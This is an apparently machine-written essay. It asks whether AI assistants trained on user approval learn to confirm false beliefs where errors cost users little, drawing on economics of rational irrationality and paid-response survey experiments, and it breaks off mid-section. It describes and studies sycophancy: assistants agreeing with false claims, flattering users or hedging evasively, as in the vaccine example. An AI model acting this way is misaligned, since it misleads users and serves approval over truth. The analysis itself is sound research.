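# Will AI assistants indulge false beliefs where errors cost users nothing?

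## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A common explanation is that developers train assistants partly on which answers people like, and people can like an answer for reasons other than its truth. If this is right, sycophancy should vary by subject, because people have more reason to want the truth about some things than about others.

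Suppose Ruth and Colin use the same AI assistant. Ruth is about to send money to her brother abroad and believes that her bank makes no charge for the transfer. The bank actually charges $40, and a rival would do it for $5. Colin believes that crime rose under a president he dislikes, when it fell. Both ask the assistant whether they are right. If it agrees with Ruth, she loses $35. If it agrees with Colin, he loses nothing and has the small pleasure of feeling right about a politician he can't stand. Ruth therefore has much more reason than Colin to prefer an assistant that corrects her, and an assistant trained on the reactions of people like these might learn to correct her and humour him.

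### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it endorses a user's belief, plan or self-image when it should have corrected or qualified it. The word comes from human flatterers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a measure of the trait in assistants, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who do whatever it takes to make you "short-term happy". The definition that later became popular is narrower and covers only the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones.

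The term "sycophancy" has since broadened again. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers that apply it to behaviours as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and holding back criticism. They sort these behaviours by whether the assistant endorses the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or by implication. Ruth and Colin each hold a false belief that anyone could check against a record. A confirming response endorses that belief, and a correcting response says that it is false.

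An assistant can confirm a false belief indirectly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. An answer that mentions "various theories" and calls the picture complex and still debated never asserts the claim, but leaves the user thinking the question is open. They call that answer clearly sycophantic.

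Agreement is often the right response. If crime had risen, an assistant that argued with Colin would be rejecting a true belief. Bhattacharjee's team therefore judge the user's claim before they judge the assistant's answer. Their scheme separates claims that the evidence refutes from claims that merely lack support, claims on which experts disagree, claims that rest on faith or values, and reports of personal experience that outsiders can't check. Colin's dislike of the president belongs with the values, so an assistant shouldn't correct it, but his statement about the crime rate can be checked against evidence.

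Politeness is also compatible with correction. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question; the response moves towards that cue; and the move damages epistemic integrity, their term for the answer's grounding in evidence, its handling of uncertainty or its willingness to correct. An assistant could tell Colin that many people share his impression, that a run of bad news stories would give it to anyone, and that the recorded figures nevertheless fell. That answer is warm but not sycophantic by this test, though it would be if the assistant kept the sympathy and left out the figures.

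A wrong answer can also come from ignorance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model correctly answers a neutrally worded version of the question. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) similarly define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message signals, and they exclude errors the model would have made without the signal. If an assistant wrongly says that crime rose, this is sycophancy when it says so only to people who already think so, but ignorance when it tells everyone.

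### How an assistant learns from approval

An assistant begins as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows such a model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to governors, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers therefore first train the model to imitate good answers to example questions.

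Developers next collect preference data. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the best one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers usually record only which answer won. Other interfaces show one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a single number that estimates how much people would like the answer.

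The last step is optimisation. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Suppose raters saw a hundred pairs of answers to people like Colin and in sixty picked the answer that confirmed the person's belief. The reward model would tend to score confirmation higher on such prompts, and optimisation would push the assistant towards confirming, although nobody involved had decided that crime rose.

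Real training is more complicated than this outline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers seldom run the sequence just once, because they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Preference training is also only one part of the process. Lambert describes a newer kind of training that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and other AI models now supply many of the judgments that people used to make. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things its reward signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The balance between these signals affects how the assistant behaves.

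Approval from ordinary users can enter training fairly directly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company wrote afterwards that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its chatbot would put a heart on a message, and combined that model's scores with separate scores for helpfulness and safety (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another production system, which chose answers to train on by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

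None of these signals records why the person approved. Lambert stresses that the winning answer in a comparison need not be correct; it only has to look better than the alternative. The person's choice also doesn't show what they stood to lose from a false answer.

### Whose stakes

"Stakes" means how much depends on being right, and it is easy to use the word without saying for whom. At least three parties could lose from an error: the user, other people, and whoever judges the answers used in training.

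The private cost of error is what a person who holds a false belief can expect to lose by acting on it. For Ruth it is $35. Colin's one obvious way to act on his belief is to vote, and a single vote rarely decides an election. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $10,000 to him, and his vote has a one in ten million chance of settling the election. If his mistake about crime leads him to vote for the worse candidate, it costs him a tenth of a cent on average. A potential loss can influence people only if they are aware of it. A patient who is certain that a herbal tea will clear an infection may be at serious risk, but she may think that being wrong would do her little harm, or not realize that she could be wrong.

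The social cost of error is the total harm a false belief does to everyone, including people outside the conversation. Colin's belief does him almost no harm, but if several million voters share it, they may choose a worse government or a useless crime policy, and everyone then lives under it. Private and social cost can differ in everyday life too. A healthy young man who wrongly thinks his flu is no longer contagious faces little risk himself when he visits a hospital ward, but he puts the patients at considerable risk.

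A paid rater who compares two answers to Ruth's question isn't sending any money himself. He may lose work if a supervisor catches him approving false statements, or he may lose nothing, but his risk is much the same when the next prompt is about crime. So the user's risk of a large personal loss gives the rater no reason of his own to be careful.

How much preference data reflects what users have at stake therefore depends on who rates the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe three well-known collections that handle this differently. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from real users who typed their own prompts. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, which required them to imagine a stake. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Lambert relays a question, inspired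 by the researcher John Schulman, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers to avoid sycophancy. An independent rater would not be attached to Ruth's or Colin's beliefs, but would not have $35 at risk either.

Published measures of stakes do not always distinguish between these parties. Bhattacharjee's team label a claim low, medium or high according to the harm that would probably follow if the assistant wrongly agreed, judging each claim for the particular user in the conversation. This is close to private cost, except that the label reflects harm that an outside judge foresees and the user may not. The team would probably label Colin's belief "low", whatever its effect on the country.

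Developers' reasons for opposing sycophancy can leave the same gap. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, links its objection to sycophancy to the user's wellbeing and warns against technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment". The argument fits Ruth well, since she enjoys the answer tonight and is harmed by it tomorrow. Colin's belief may never harm him, so the reason to correct him must be something else, perhaps honesty, which the constitution also asks for, or concern for the people his belief affects.

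### The prediction

Put together, these ideas give a prediction about assistants that learn from users' approval. It has four links.

1. People indulge false beliefs when error is cheap for them, and give such beliefs up when error would cost them something.
2. Users therefore approve of confirming responses on the subjects where error is cheap, and prefer correcting responses where it is costly.
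3. Their approval enters the data on which developers train assistants.
4. The model learns to confirm false beliefs on the cheap subjects and not elsewhere.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The claim about belief is a version of what the economist Bryan Caplan calls rational irrationality. It assumes that Colin's belief has some comfort value, meaning that he gains something from holding it or hearing it confirmed, whether or not it is true. He may gain nothing; perhaps he read a misleading headline and would drop the idea as soon as he saw the figures. He may also not believe it, and say it only to show which side he is on. The claim could also be false if people cling to comforting beliefs even when these ruin them, as some gamblers seem to.

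Even if people indulge errors that do them no harm, they may not want an assistant to join in. Colin could enjoy grumbling about crime with his friends and still expect an assistant to behave like an encyclopaedia. Ruth, meanwhile, reacts to the answer when she reads it, before the bank has taken its $40, and at that moment "no charge" is the more welcome answer. The money at risk makes her approve of a correction only if it also makes her want to check, or at least take a warning seriously. Otherwise users will reward confirmation on every subject, whether or not the error could hurt them.

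Users' approval may have little effect on the assistant's training. Users rarely click to show approval. In the data that Han and colleagues used, about one message in a thousand had received a heart. Paid raters may follow written instructions to prefer the accurate answer, and a developer can give user approval little or no weight.

The model itself must learn where to stop agreeing, which is difficult. Shapira and colleagues describe how a reward model might learn a general rule that agreement is good, and an assistant trained on that rule would mislead Ruth as well as Colin. Rewards for correctness could have the opposite effect, so that a model trained on checkable questions also corrected people about politics. An assistant that agrees with everybody is sycophantic, but it would be evidence against this prediction, which is about a difference between subjects.

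Finding that difference would not settle the matter either. The subjects on which errors have little consequence for users may also be ones where the facts are harder to establish or assistants know less. Agreement can also have causes other than approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the instructions given to AI judges and the user profile that some assistants read before answering as separate possible causes. So an assistant could humour Colin and correct Ruth without having learned to do so from people like them.

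## How people trade accuracy against comfort in what they believe

The claim that people indulge false beliefs when being wrong does them little harm comes from economics. Economists usually assume that people want true beliefs because true beliefs help them get other things they want. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan adds that people also enjoy some beliefs more than others, whatever the evidence. Colin likes his belief about crime much as he might like oranges. On this account, he decides how far to indulge the belief roughly as he decides how many oranges to buy, by considering what he would have to give up.

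### Irrationality as a good with a price

Caplan offers three kinds of evidence that people have preferences over beliefs. First, he notices by introspection that he likes to think he is right, apart from anything he would lose by being wrong. Second, other people describe such preferences, as in the memoirs of former Communists who found giving up their faith agonizing. Third, people's mistakes follow a pattern. It is suspicious that a deluded man concludes he is Napoleon but never Napoleon's dishwasher, though misleading evidence could conceivably explain his belief. In graduate lecture notes, Caplan (2001) says such beliefs give people comfort, security and a sense of identity, spare them thinking that is often hard and discouraging, and may win them better treatment from people they depend on. These benefits are all part of a belief's comfort value.

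False beliefs differ in how much they harm the people who hold them. Someone who thinks oranges cost a dollar when they cost 50 cents buys too few of them. Someone who thinks the earth began in 4004 BC still gets up, drives to work and has dinner, so the mistake does them no harm. The harm also depends on who makes the mistake. Most people can safely believe that the American Civil War came before the Revolution, but a history student could fail an exam over it.

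Caplan then draws a demand curve for irrationality. The quantity is how far a person's belief departs from the unbiased one, and the price is the wealth she gives up for each further unit of departure. As the price rises, she chooses less bias. Most economists implicitly assume that the curve is a vertical line at zero, meaning that people want no irrationality even when it is free. Caplan is most interested in a curve very close to this line. A person with such a curve gives up her bias at almost any positive price but indulges it fully when it is free, so she would seem sensible when shopping but might hold absurd beliefs about politics.

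Voters lose almost nothing by voting on a false belief, because a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan imagines a voter who would be $1,000 worse off under trade protection but gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that protection makes people richer. If p is the chance that her vote decides the election, holding the belief and voting on it is worth 10 − 1,000p dollars to her, which is positive whenever p is below 1%. In a national election, p is far lower. Akerlof (1989) had already argued in *The Economics Of Illusion* that voters have almost no incentive to use information without bias.

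The same person can benefit from giving up a comforting belief in one situation but not in another. In History News Network's *In Praise of the Study of Folly*, Caplan observes that many citizens of poor countries are eager to move to rich ones but seldom vote for parties that promise to copy the rich countries' policies. Giving up the belief that their country is the best in the world gets them a much higher income when they migrate but gains them nothing when they vote.

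The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Caplan's book that if voters lose nothing by being irrational, one might expect them to believe almost anything. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Myth of the Rational Academic*, he notes that many people believe in astrology, yet few demand that their leaders use it, and he could not see what in the theory stops them. Caplan answers that people stop when they have had enough, and that nobody gorges on free pizza if he hates Italian food. So people don't hold a false belief just because it does them little harm. Hardly anyone takes comfort in a wrong figure for the melting point of tin, for example, so hardly anyone has a reason to hold on to one. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, since an economist who infers comfort from the errors people make can explain any error at all. A fair test needs a separate measure of which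 beliefs people find comforting.

### Why ignorance is not enough

Economists' older explanation for voters' mistakes is rational ignorance. Learning about candidates' records takes time and does a voter almost no good if her vote won't decide anything, so she sensibly stays uninformed. Caplan says rationally ignorant people tire of the search for truth, while rationally irrational people actively avoid it.

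Caplan thinks ignorance alone doesn't explain three features of political opinion. If voters were merely uninformed, their mistakes would be random, some too high and some too low, but he finds that the public's errors about economics lean in one direction. Uninformed voters would also be tentative, yet many are both ignorant and certain. And they would be glad to learn, yet many treat contrary evidence as a threat. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, likewise treat anger at a challenge as a sign that someone is protecting a belief, because a person who had merely reasoned badly would have no reason to resent more data.

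AI assistants let people look up information with almost no effort, but the two explanations imply different reactions to being corrected by one. If Colin is wrong about crime only because looking up the figures was never worth his time, a correction helps him and he should welcome it. If he enjoys the belief, the correction takes away some of that enjoyment.

### Rationality on standby

Caplan proposes that people can choose their errors without first working out the truth, comparing it with a more pleasant alternative, and then forgetting it. They reason normally about subjects on which they have no feelings. On other subjects they believe whatever feels best, but keep their rationality on "standby", "ready to engage when error is dangerous". When they notice a question where a mistake would hurt them, they become more careful and weigh the distress of losing an illusion against the harm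 of keeping it.

For example, many of Caplan's students become angry when he tells them that pushing up wages increases unemployment. But when the same students apply for jobs and must name a salary, they don't ask for a million dollars, because they know that asking for more makes them less likely to be hired. Offers to bet have a similar effect. Someone who is "sure" that world poverty will get worse over the next decade usually declines to give ten-to-one odds on it, and Caplan thinks many such people really do become less confident when offered the bet.

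Caplan also applies the idea to dictators. Marxist philosophers objected to modern genetics and physics. Stalin let the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko take over Soviet biology, which badly harmed farming, but he left the physicists alone. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had warned that a state that rejected relativity and quantum mechanics would have to do without the atomic bomb. Caplan concedes that a list of examples proves nothing, and each of these has another explanation. Stalin may never have believed the philosophy, and the students may know more about their own job prospects than about labour markets.

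The weakest part of the account is what Caplan calls the key assumption, that people "on some level" have accurate expectations about how much their comforting beliefs will harm them. Ruth may have no such expectation. In *Is Your Rationality on Standby?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could test their beliefs by imagining that an error would have serious consequences, but he suspects that imagination is unreliable here and would prefer real bets. His doubt also applies to raters who are told to judge answers as though they had asked the question themselves.

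### Other models of the same trade-off

In Bet On It's *The Contributions of William T. Dickens*, Caplan names a 1982 paper by George Akerlof and Caplan's former teacher William Dickens as a major influence on rational irrationality. The paper considers workers who are drawn into hazardous jobs by higher wages and later come to think of those jobs as safe, as FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts. Brunnermeier and Parker add in *Optimal Expectations* that these workers choose the industry with accurate beliefs, knowing that they will later deceive themselves about its hazards and may then not pay for safety equipment. The false belief relieves their fear but could kill them, so people can hold a belief that puts them in danger if the truth is frightening enough.

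In Brunnermeier and Parker's own model the comfort comes from looking forward to things. An investor who overestimates her returns is happier today, but she also invests badly and ends up with less. The model gives her the beliefs that maximise her average happiness over time, counting both the anticipation and the result. With one period of waiting and one of consumption, this average is

W = ½(Ê[u] + E[u])

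where u is her satisfaction from what she finally consumes, Ê[u] is how much of it she expects given her biased beliefs, and E[u] is how much she will get on average given the true odds.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, some optimism is usually worth having. Suppose the investor starts with accurate beliefs and the best possible portfolio, then becomes slightly too hopeful. Her pleasure in the future rises in proportion to the bias. Her portfolio moves slightly away from the best one, but near the best choice a small change makes very little difference. The loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, so for a small enough bias the gain is larger. Where errors do more harm, biases should therefore be smaller but seldom zero, whereas a person with Caplan's near-vertical demand curve would have practically no bias once errors cost money. The model also limits what people can believe.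 Someone can exaggerate her chances of winning a lottery only if she holds a ticket.

Bénabou and Tirole describe three ways people hold on to comforting beliefs. A person may avoid the news, as people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. She may receive the news and then discount or forget it. Or she may act in a way that reassures her, like a patient who takes on strenuous activities to prove to herself that nothing is wrong. They add that false confidence, besides being comforting, can make people work harder and help them convince others.

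Bénabou and Tirole agree with Caplan that emotions and desires distort beliefs more when individuals lose little by being wrong. But they also describe a case in which a larger stake makes self-deception worse. The more a house is worth, the more an owner who can't easily sell has to fear from a fall in prices, and the more tempted she is to ignore bad news. They cite a study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong of 400 managers who worked in mortgage securitisation on Wall Street before the financial crisis. These managers had excellent information and a lot of money at risk, but they were more likely than lawyers and financial analysts outside the property business to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell.

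"High stakes" can therefore describe two opposite situations. Ruth can avoid her loss by learning the truth, so with a larger fee she loses more by being wrong. A homeowner who can do nothing about falling prices gains little from learning about them, so a larger house mainly makes optimism more comforting. Many medical questions combine the two. A patient with a worrying lump could die from believing that it is harmless, and because her life is at stake, she badly wants to believe it.

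### Whether anyone can choose a belief

People can't usually believe things at will. Nobody who sees rain outside can decide to think it is dry, even for a large reward. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman made a similar argument against Caplan in an online debate. Cato Unbound's *why not irrationality* (2006) quotes his claim that nobody "needs an incentive to believe in what he thinks is true". He says Caplan can call religious believers irrational only by supposing that they know their beliefs are false, in which case they don't hold them. In Cato Unbound's *Truth Isn’t Self-Evident; Mistake Isn’t Deliberate* (2006), Friedman instead attributes false beliefs to ignorance and honest error. He argues that even highly educated people take in information through theories about how the world works, and that these theories are usually wrong and make people dogmatic.

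Caplan replies that people can avoid the truth without first knowing it. He compares this to starting a car, which a driver does without thinking about each step, though she could say what had gone wrong if she skipped one. Similarly, a person can examine a welcome claim less closely than an unwelcome one without deciding to believe something false. She controls how hard she looks, and her belief follows from what she finds. Bénabou and Tirole's examples fit this reply because people can choose to refuse a medical test.

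This reply doesn't fully answer another form of the objection. When we explain what someone does by giving his reasons, he should normally be able to hear the explanation and carry on. But Colin could hardly go on treating his belief that crime rose as well founded if he realised that he held it because it pleased him. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid the problem by assuming that the whole process is unconscious, so people never learn that their beliefs are biased. "Choice" is then only a convenient description of a mind that responds to costs, and whether minds respond this way is a question for experiments.

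The prediction about assistants doesn't require the full theory to be true, because clicking a thumbs-up button is an ordinary voluntary act. If Colin likes an answer that confirms his belief, his clicks can reward the assistant for it even if he didn't choose the belief.

### Saying something and believing it

Colin may say that crime rose without believing it, the way a football fan shouts that his team is the best in the world. This would be an expressive response, an answer that shows loyalty or feeling and that the speaker doesn't believe, or believes less than it suggests. If he sincerely believes that crime rose, partly because of what the belief does for him, it is an expressive belief.

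Bryan Caplan summarises a theory of voting by the political theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. In their theory, a voter may know that tariffs will make the country poorer and still vote for them, because her vote lets her express her patriotism and won't change the outcome. Caplan instead describes a protectionist who sincerely thinks that tariffs make the country richer. He finds this more realistic because few supporters of tariffs regard them as harmful, and a policy would lose much of its emotional appeal for people who knew that it did damage. He allows that both accounts can be true of the same person.

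People can also use beliefs to show that they belong to a group, and a member who doubts what the group believes risks his standing. Caplan notes that odd opinions about history could never hurt a man alone on a desert island. Once a second person arrives, the danger is "deviance, not error": if everyone else holds a bizarre belief, the accurate person suffers. This penalty for being right offsets some of the harm a shared falsehood does to the believer, and can outweigh it.

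People can signal a belief they don't hold, but they are more convincing when they are sincere. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, who told some participants in advance that they could later earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well on a test. These participants became 50% more overconfident about their results than the rest, and the people they met rated them more highly. So a person who at first only displays loyalty has some reason to come to believe what he says.

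People may value expressing their views even when nobody is watching. In another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole report, Bursztyn and colleagues offered men in Pakistan a bonus worth a fifth of a day's wage if they would anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government for the money. A quarter refused. Users may likewise not drop their group's opinions when talking to an assistant, even though the conversation is fairly private.

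A correction affects users differently depending on whether they believe a claim or are only cheering for their side. If Colin sincerely believes that crime rose, a correction threatens his belief. If he is only cheering, he learns nothing he didn't already suspect, although he may still find the correction tactless or wish he had been given a line to use against his opponents. Researchers try to distinguish cheering from belief by paying people for correct answers to political questions.

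### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a person can choose a degree of bias b, where 0 is the accurate belief and 1 is fully accepting a comforting falsehood. Bias gives her comfort worth v·b but causes a loss of s·b². As with the investor, the loss grows with the square of the bias because a slightly wrong belief leads to a nearly right decision. Similarly, if the orange buyer's demand curve is a straight line, doubling her mistake about the price quadruples her loss.

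She picks the bias b that maximizes v·b − s·b². An extra unit of bias adds v − 2s·b, which falls to zero at b = v/(2s). If v/(2s) is above 1, she stops at 1. With a comfort value v of 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Private cost of error (s) | Bias she would choose (b) | Value to her of full confirmation (v − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | about 0.17 | −1 |

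The last column applies if she accepts whatever an assistant tells her. A confirming response takes her to b = 1, which is worth v − s, and a correcting response takes her to b = 0, which is worth 0. She prefers confirmation when s is below v and correction when s is above v. If the comfort v and the harm s both triple, as they might for the patient with the lump, her chosen bias doesn't change.

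In the same example, at s = 0.5 she is indifferent between full confirmation and full correction, but she prefers an answer that leaves her half convinced, which is worth 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. So where errors do moderate harm, users who trade accuracy against comfort should most like an answer that hints that the belief is true without quite saying so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe one such answer, an evasive reply about vaccines and autism. A study that offers people only a flat yes and a flat no would miss this preference.

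### What users should reward, and three rival accounts

If users behave like the person in the example, they should rate responses that confirm their beliefs above ones that correct them when errors would do them little harm. This difference should shrink and then reverse as the harm to them personally increases. Other accounts of user behavior make different predictions.

Users may not know that they are wrong. Ruth responds to the loss she expects, which is $35 multiplied by her own estimate of the chance that she is mistaken. If she puts that chance at 1%, the expected loss is 35 cents. If hearing "no charge" is worth 50 cents to her, she will reward the assistant that says it. Users like her will reward confirmation whatever the stakes, and may also mark down a correction as a factual error. A correction that quotes the bank's list of fees could change Ruth's rating, because it could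 raise her estimate to 50% and the expected loss to $17.50.

Some users may mind being contradicted more than being wrong. They would penalize a blunt correction about bank charges as readily as one about crime, and would respond better to a gentler correction on either subject. To detect this, a researcher has to vary the tone of an answer while keeping its content the same.

Others may value truth for itself. They would reward correction even when a false belief does them no harm, and may be annoyed to find that the assistant humoured them. By contrast, someone who merely takes no comfort in falsehood, with a comfort value of zero, has no reason to prefer either answer when nothing depends on it.

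| Kind of user | When error is cheap for the user | When error is costly for the user | What should change the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades accuracy against comfort | Prefers confirmation of comforting beliefs | Prefers correction | A higher private cost of error |
| Doesn't know she is wrong | Prefers confirmation | Prefers confirmation | Convincing evidence, or rating the answer after the loss |
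| Dislikes contradiction | Punishes blunt correction | Punishes blunt correction | Gentler wording |
| Values truth for itself | Prefers correction | Prefers correction | Doubt about whether the correction is true |

Real users presumably differ, which makes average ratings harder to interpret. Suppose that a hundred users all trade accuracy against comfort, but the values they place on comfort are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a private cost of 0.25, about 75 of them prefer confirmation, and at 0.75 about 25 do. The average preference for confirmation therefore declines gradually as the cost rises, even though each user switches at a definite point. A similar decline could appear without any trade-off if people tend to know more about subjects that affect their own money and health, and so more often recognise a correction as true. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would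 have to change the private cost of an error while keeping the question the same.

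## What happens when survey respondents are paid for correct answers

Political surveys make such an experiment possible. Respondents to an ordinary survey lose nothing by giving a false answer, so a researcher can ask everyone the same questions and pay a randomly chosen group for correct answers. If people indulge errors because they lose nothing by them, the paid group should make fewer of the errors that please them.

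Questions about a president's record produce many such errors. In the United States, unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican Ronald Reagan. In a 1988 national survey, more than 80% of strong Republicans but only about 30% of strong Democrats said that unemployment had improved (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015, *You Cannot be Serious*). Most political scientists took such gaps to mean that the two parties' supporters believed different things. But some of the Democrats who didn't report an improvement may have known that unemployment had fallen, or had no idea, and used their answer to criticize Reagan.

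### Why a partisan might give a false answer

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, call this cheerleading and describe it with a simple model. A respondent likes giving an answer that she thinks is true, likes money, and likes making her party look good. The value to her of an answer is

(1 + I) × p + c

where p is the probability she gives to the answer's being true, I is the payment for a correct answer, and c is the value she puts on cheering. The 1 represents the satisfaction of answering honestly. She gets c only if the answer flatters her party. When there are two possible answers, she gives her party's answer whenever c is at least (1 + I)(1 − 2p), with p now standing for the chance that her party's answer is the right one.

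Suppose Colin puts a weight of 0.8 on cheering and thinks there is only a 20% chance that crime rose under the president he dislikes. Without payment, the threshold is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so he says that crime rose. A payment of 1 doubles the threshold to 1.2, so he says that it fell. If he instead thinks the chance is 80%, the threshold is negative, and he says that crime rose with or without payment because he believes it.

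If Colin doesn't know the answer and puts the chance at 50%, the threshold is zero however large the payment. Each answer is equally likely to earn him the money, so he may as well give the one he enjoys. A gap that remains when people are paid could come from sincere disagreement, people who value cheering very highly, or people who don't know the answer.

Bullock and colleagues try to identify respondents who don't know the answer by adding a smaller but certain payment for saying "don't know". In their example, a correct answer earns 1 and "don't know" earns 0.75, plus 0.5 in satisfaction from admitting ignorance, for a total of 1.25. For a respondent split evenly between the answers, her party's answer is worth 1 + c, where c is the value she places on cheering for her party. She therefore says "don't know" if c is less than 0.25. A respondent who is fairly sure of the truth does better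 by stating it.

In this model a payment changes what people say but never what they believe, whereas Caplan thinks that a price can change both.

### Bullock and colleagues' two experiments

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008 as part of an internet survey of American adults. They analysed the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans, who had 20 seconds for each of twelve questions. About half also learned that each correct answer would enter them in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which the researchers estimate made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. The researchers included two obscure questions, about the price of gold in 1980 and the year Bangladesh became independent, to catch people who looked up answers. The paid group did no better on these than the unpaid group.

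The authors scored each answer from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic) and defined the partisan gap as the difference between the two parties' average scores. The table lists some of the questions from this experiment and from a second one in 2012, with the gap in points out of 100 when respondents weren't paid for correct answers.

| Question | Year asked | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| Did US deaths in Iraq rise or fall between late 2007 and early 2008? | 2008 | 24 |
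| Has inflation risen since George W. Bush took office? | 2008 | 20 |
| How old is Barack Obama? | 2008 | 5 |
| Has the budget deficit risen since Bush took office? | 2008 | −1 |
| How has unemployment changed under Obama? | 2012 | 17 |
| How much of each federal dollar goes to the military? | 2012 | 10 |
| What share of the population was born abroad? | 2012 | 1 |

Eight of the ten political questions in 2008 showed a clear partisan gap. The chance of a prize cut the average gap on these questions from 11.8 points to 5.3, or by 55%. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research by Bullock and Lenz (2019), gives the published paper's figure as 56%. More than half of the gap may therefore have come from people who valued giving the partisan answer at less than 17 cents.

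For the 2012 experiment, Bullock and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and analysed answers from 795 Democrats and Republicans. Respondents answered by moving a slider along a scale. One group received a flat bonus of 50 cents whatever they answered. Another earned a randomly set amount between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group was paid the same way for correct answers, but could instead say "don't know" and receive a fifth, a quarter or a third of that amount.

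The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was 14.5 points when respondents received a flat bonus, 5.8 when they were paid for correct answers, and 2.8 when they were also paid for answering "don't know". Compared with the flat bonus, the gap fell by 60% and 80%, and the published version gives the same percentages. On the question about unemployment under Bush, gaps of these sizes would put Democrats' average answer about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points above Republicans'.

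Ten cents is a hundred times what Colin could expect to lose by voting on his mistake about crime. If people are like Caplan's voter, who gives up her bias at almost any positive price, then the first few cents should remove most of the gap. The results roughly fit this prediction, since a payment of 10 cents cut the gap by 56% and a payment of $1 cut it by 80%. However, 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did, which suggests that the groups were too small to trace a demand curve. The group with the flat bonus had only 156 members, even before the analysis excluded those who supported neither party.

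### Paying people to admit ignorance

Respondents chose "don't know" for nearly half of the questions when that answer earned money. Bullock and Lenz report that respondents chose it for only 15% of the questions when it was available but earned nothing.

When "don't know" paid 20% as much as a correct answer, 46% of answers were "don't know", even though a blind guess would have paid about as much on average. An answer counted as correct if the slider's marker, which covered a fifth of the scale, overlapped the true figure, so a blind guess had about one chance in five of being right. For someone who could rule out even a fifth of the scale, the chance rose to one in four, and guessing was worth more on average than "don't know". Some people may have preferred a certain few cents to a gamble, but many seem to have known that they had almost no idea of the answer.

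Paying for correct answers reduced the gap to 40% of its original size, and also paying for "don't know" answers reduced it to 20%. Without the second payment, a researcher could have mistaken the whole 40% for sincere disagreement. In the published version, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this.

The authors placed every "don't know" at the same neutral point on the scale, so a Democrat and a Republican who both took the money for that answer counted as agreeing. The fall of 80% therefore shows that Democrats and Republicans were willing to drop the partisan answer, not that they came to hold the same beliefs.

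Surveys can get part of this effect without paying respondents. In *A Measurement Gap?*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2023) assigned 1,253 people to different versions of nine questions on subjects such as Obama's birthplace and voter fraud. One version imitated commercial polls by offering no "don't know" option and sometimes mentioning that "some people believe" the false claim. In that version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party. When the survey offered "don't know" and told people that it was fine not to know, the gap fell by 40%, to 21 points. Removing only the "some people believe" wording did not change the gap. A good part of the usual gap therefore comes from pressing people for an opinion they don't have.

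### An appeal that worked as well as money

Prior and colleagues surveyed two nationally representative samples, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person answered five questions about economic facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt or the price of petrol. A randomly chosen part of each sample earned money for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in favour of the respondent's party minus the percentage that were wrong against it.

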